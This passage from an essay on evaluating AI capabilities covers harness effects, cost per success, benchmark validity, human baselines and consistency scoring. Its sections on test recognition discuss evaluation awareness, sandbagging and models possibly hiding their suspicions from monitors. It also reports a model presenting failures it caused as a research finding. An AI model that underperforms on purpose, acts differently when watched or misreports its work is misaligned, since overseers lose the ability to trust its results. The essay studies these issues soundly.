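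The harness further complicates the question of what counts as one test-taker. Opus 5 in ARC Prize's software and Opus 5 in AVO could count as one test-taker in two conditions or as two test-takers. Counting them separately would be a problem for a study that looks for common abilities across many systems, because ten harnesses around one model would look like ten independent subjects. But an evaluator can give the same model the same task again with only one component of the harness changed, which is an advantage over psychologists, whose subjects would remember the first attempt.

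If a model is more like a population of possible attempts, evaluators have to decide how to summarise those attempts. When a model gets four attempts at each task, an evaluator can report the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the share solved every time. The table compares two imaginary models that both average 50%. The first has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The second always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. METR found that GPT-5 behaves roughly like the second model on tasks that take people about two hours.

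| Model | Average | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance on every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Mixed | 50% | 65% | 35% |

A model's best attempt is the right measure when someone can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest, as with a proof that software can check. The share of tasks it solves on every attempt matters more when a single failure would have serious consequences. Two models can have the same average score even though one is far more dependable.

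ARC Prize uses a single run, so small differences between its scores mean little. With 55 private games, failing one game completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, more than the range of Astra's adapter scores in the table. The 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement is the highest of several runs at different effort levels, and another level might well have scored highest in a second series. This variation hardly affects the comparison between 62.7% and 99.9%.

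### Paying for a higher score

More attempts and longer thinking cost money, so a score also depends on the budget. An early example is OpenAI's o3, which was tested on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes one test with 6 samples per puzzle and another with 1,024. o3 scored 75.7% on the first and 87.5% on the second, which used 172 times as much computation, according to figures from Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Each score describes o3 only at that budget, so a reader who saw only the second would badly misjudge what the model could do at an ordinary price.

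ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost. ARC Prize says the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and its testing policy sets the same limit for each run. All eight Astra runs in the table above cost more than that, so ARC Prize evidently makes exceptions. The leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as failures, so under a strict limit a poor harness would lower the score in two ways. The model would play worse, and it would use up its budget sooner if it had to rethink the game on every turn.

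ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices. This is what a customer needs to know, but it is a poor measure of computation, because companies can change their prices without changing the model. Astra's price per token is two and a half times Sol's, so Astra would look much less efficient even if the two produced the same amount of text. Reporting tokens as well as dollars would avoid this problem.

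Cost per success is often more informative than success rate or cost per attempt alone. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is c/p. A system that succeeds 10% of the time at $5 per attempt costs $50 per success, while one that succeeds 80% of the time at $60 per attempt costs $75. The less reliable system is cheaper if checking the answers costs little. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting cost per success because a low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can afford to keep trying.

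### What a failure shows

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a system's best performance. Because results depend on it, success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A system that solves a task without cheating has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been held back by a bad prompt, too small a budget or software that dropped something important. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on TR87, which looked like inability until it scored 97.1% with another harness. Either explanation could still account for its two scores of zero on BP35.

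The effects can be large outside games too. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models tried to break into simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should call such a result a lower bound, since nobody knows where performance would level off. It also reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its own cyberattack tests when the harness used compaction, the technique that later helped Sol.

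Success is also limited evidence of a model's ability, because the ability may come from the harness. ARC Prize's own program scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, without understanding any of them. Engineers who put enough effort into elicitation can end up doing the task themselves, and there is no sharp boundary between the two. The best available check is to test the same harness on tasks its builders have never seen, so AVO's score on the private games would be more informative than its score on the public ones.

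OpenAI recommends choosing the harness according to the claim being tested. To find out what a system could do, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. To find out which of two models is better, they should fix the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and use either one shared harness or a standard set chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example of the second approach. When METR changed its tasks and software, it retested models. ARC Prize had earlier changed its prompt but decided it couldn't afford to retest models.

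OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own product. The advice is sensible because it guards against scores that leave out features OpenAI's customers have, but OpenAI has a stake in the outcome. A competitor's model may depend on different features, so a comparison run only in Codex could repeat the problem that OpenAI found in ARC Prize's software.

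## Problems that recur whichever method is used

Even with a carefully chosen harness, a score can be a poor guide to what a system can do. Several weaknesses recur across very different methods, and most also affect tests of people.

### From a score to a claim

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of 445 language-model benchmarks justify what they claim to measure. They started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, picked out 522 that seemed to introduce a benchmark of language models' abilities. Twenty-nine experts then rejected 77 of these and answered 21 questions about each of the others. They found that:

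- 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it.
- 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get.
- 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Choosing data because it is easy to get can distort a benchmark. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A high score therefore doesn't show how well a model would handle larger numbers, which are hard for language models. Even a good benchmark can mix several abilities. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, requires reading comprehension as well as reasoning, though Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid. They suggest rating how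 much of each skill every problem requires, as ADeLe does.

The percentages are approximate because when two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it ends in 2024, before ADeLe, METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3. It is good evidence about ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether these newer methods do better.

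A score also means less if the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard questions. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible for 16 of them.

The best remedy comes from psychology. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking whether a test's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different traits (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 AI benchmarks. The second check is harder to apply to AI models, because newer models are usually better than older ones at almost everything, so even scores on unrelated tests correlate. Comparing models of similar overall strength would help.

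Independent reviews are a simpler safeguard. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Epoch AI's verdicts on eight benchmarks in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch verified one, called three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### The return of the human yardstick

Researchers who write new tasks for machines often still compare the results with human performance. About a third of the benchmarks in the 2025 review had a human baseline. In others, the comparison is less visible because people chose which tasks to include.

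Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of elementary prompts, shows how selecting tasks by human performance can affect a model's score. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 groups of prompts and dropped 64 because fewer than three of four people had solved the original task. But people and models find different tasks simple. People scored lowest on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76%) and highest on vision tasks (84%), while models scored 98% and 83% on the same categories, although on a smaller set of tasks. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Removing the tasks that people found hard therefore probably made the benchmark harder for models.

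Some of the human mistakes resembled those that people associate with chatbots. Three of the four people named a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened.

Tests of practical work also depend on which occupations their designers choose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that select occupations by their share of the economy, because the effects of AI are very uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. Both approaches start from jobs that people already do, so neither would include work that only a machine could do, such as rereading all of a large company's past contracts before each new decision.

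The remedy is to choose a standard that fits the claim. For a claim that a machine can replace a professional, the right standard is the professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes such a test, the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with work that a paid professional delivered. For a claim about general ability, evaluators should add a reference that doesn't come from people, such as the optimal solution to a puzzle or the result of a simple program. When they use human scores, they should publish the whole range, because a single figure may not show whether it describes a typical person or an expert.

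### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is or may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The figure is less informative without knowing how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would be a poor guide to whether it was being tested, and it would have trouble behaving differently in tests and real tasks, whereas at 5% it could tell them apart well. A model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it.

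If a model often recognises that it is being tested, this is a serious problem for tests of behaviour, because the model might behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Capability scores are less vulnerable. Unless the model cheats, its success still counts even if it knew about the test, just as a student's correct proof counts in an exam. But a failure could mean that the model held back, which gives evaluators another reason, besides poor elicitation, to treat a low score as a lower bound.

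Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that by December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found that models could sometimes sandbag when a prompt told them to, but had found no evidence that they did it spontaneously. Those findings may now be out of date. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often recognise a test. Recognising a test makes sandbagging easier, though it isn't evidence that models do it.

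Psychologists who assess injury claims have long had to look for strategic underperformance, although CMS describes it as untypical of people. One method is to show a person 50 pictures, then pair each with a new one and ask which of the two they saw before. A person who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing, and the chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 0.3%. Anyone who scores that low probably recognises the right answers and avoids them. The same check can be used on a model, but it will miss one that aims for a believable mediocre score.

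In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the results of an auditing game that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Evaluators can also make tests harder for a model to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

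To measure the effect on capability scores, an evaluator could give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. Comparing cases where the model did and didn't suspect a test would be much weaker. At a rate of 96%, only 40 cases in 1,000 would be free of suspicion, and those might be unusual in other ways. The comparison would also depend on the model writing down its suspicions. The AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a lower rate in a future model could mean only that it no longer writes its suspicions down.

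### Averages that hide unreliability

On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistent. The scoring shows how a small number of errors can have such a large effect. Each model answers every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

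C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Six correct answers give a chance of 100%, five give 33% (5/15), and four give 7% (1/15). A group's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. A model that makes one mistake in a group's 24 answers therefore has a single-try accuracy of 96% and a consistency score of 33% on that group.

The top five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If their errors fell evenly and at random, they would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. They did much better because their errors cluster. Averaged over all the models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from prompts that it got right only some of the time. A user can reduce the occasional errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but repetition won't help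 with prompts that the model gets wrong every time.

The two scores can also show very different gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Some of that gap is unrelated to ability, because Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which alone lowered its score by 4.4 points.

A failed group rarely means that a model lacks the whole skill. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a group, it usually failed only one of the four. Different models also often failed the same prompt. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had checked that prompt by hand for ambiguity, so it probably exposes a shared weakness rather than a faulty question.

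Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's errors. A second model audited the answers marked wrong and found that 3% of them, or about 0.3% of all answers, might have been correct. If such errors were spread evenly, they would affect nearly 5% of runs of sixteen answers.

Averages over subjects hide differences between them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's capability index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164, so a programmer who relied on the overall score would have chosen the weaker model for the job.

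The best remedy is to publish the consistency score next to the average, with results by subject, and to require as many successes in a row as the intended use does. Tests for people rarely measure consistency this way, because a person remembers the first attempt. If people's errors were spread evenly, their 90.8% accuracy on these tasks would give sixteen correct answers in a row about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because people's errors are likely to cluster too.

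### From scores to work

A benchmark score is most useful if it predicts how well a system will do a job. In early November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. On these tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

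*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) discusses an earlier round in which a model's score was the share of requirements its work met, from the list Epoch would use to judge an employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, but their work on every task would have needed revision or a fresh start. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

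Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks miss such problems. Most benchmarks contain tasks that are easy to grade, while the models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgement. Developers also sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as schools coach students for the SAT.

The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, because the earlier round had only 11 tasks. If the later round was about as large, and the difference between the two models varied by 30 points from task to task, the gap would be slightly less than twice its standard error. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task from the earlier round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Adding one task with a full score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the score will understate progress.

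Other tests of practical work don't settle which model is better. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. The two evaluations use tasks from different fields, so both results could be right.

How evaluators treat partly successful work matters even more. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project unless the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, the highest rate the Center for AI Safety had measured, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. An agent can score low on whole projects but high on individual requirements, because a single unmet requirement can make a project fail.

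The best but most expensive remedy is for an organisation considering a model to try it on a sample of its own work, have people judge the results by their usual standards, and report both the average and the share of work it would accept without changes. Employers have a similar problem with applicants, since an exam result is only a rough guide to how someone will do a job. But employers can draw on records of many earlier employees, whereas a new model has no such record and its successor may arrive within months.

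### How the methods compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the studies of each method. "Serious" means that a weakness could overturn a method's main conclusions, "moderate" that it could distort them, and "minor" that it should make little difference.

| Yardstick | Weak link to ability | Human yardstick | Evaluation awareness | Hidden unreliability | Poor prediction of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
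| Mathematical definition | Serious | Moderate | Minor | Moderate | Little evidence |
| Learning efficiency | Moderate | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Little evidence |
| Controlled environments | Minor | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Little evidence |
| Rated task demands | Moderate | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Little evidence |
| Machine-only abilities | Serious | Minor | Serious | Moderate | Little evidence |
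| Problems beyond human reach | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Serious | Serious |
| Automated search | Serious | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Little evidence |

Mathematical definitions have a "moderate" rating for the human yardstick problem because, although their formulas don't mention people, researchers have judged the resulting tests by whether they rank agents in the order people expect. Evaluation awareness is a minor issue for these tests because most of the agents were simple learning programs that couldn't recognize they were being tested.

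Methods that use rated task demands are more exposed to sandbagging. ADeLe infers an ability from the level at which a model starts to fail. If a model deliberately failed every question above level 3, its curve would look ordinary, and evaluators would conclude that its ability was about 3. In tests of machine-only abilities, the instructions often reveal what the researchers hope to find. Lindsey, for example, told models that researchers could inject thoughts into them. The same problem occurs in human psychology experiments, where participants try to guess the purpose and behave accordingly.

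A proof of an open problem is valid whether or not the model thought it was being tested, so test awareness matters little in evaluations that use open problems. Unreliability matters much more, because a record or a solved problem shows only the best of an unknown number of attempts. In controlled environments, researchers can expose inconsistent behaviour by running many close variants of each test. Automated search methods vary in how well they address unreliability. Automated Capability Discovery accepts a pass rate of 60%, while XLand's designers looked at agents' worst games first.

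The ratings in the last column mostly reflect a lack of research. Few people have checked whether a good score in Animal-AI or on an introspection test predicts anything about a system's work. Problems beyond human reach have the worst rating partly because researchers have checked and found large gaps, such as the one Naam found between METR's time horizons and companies' internal figures.
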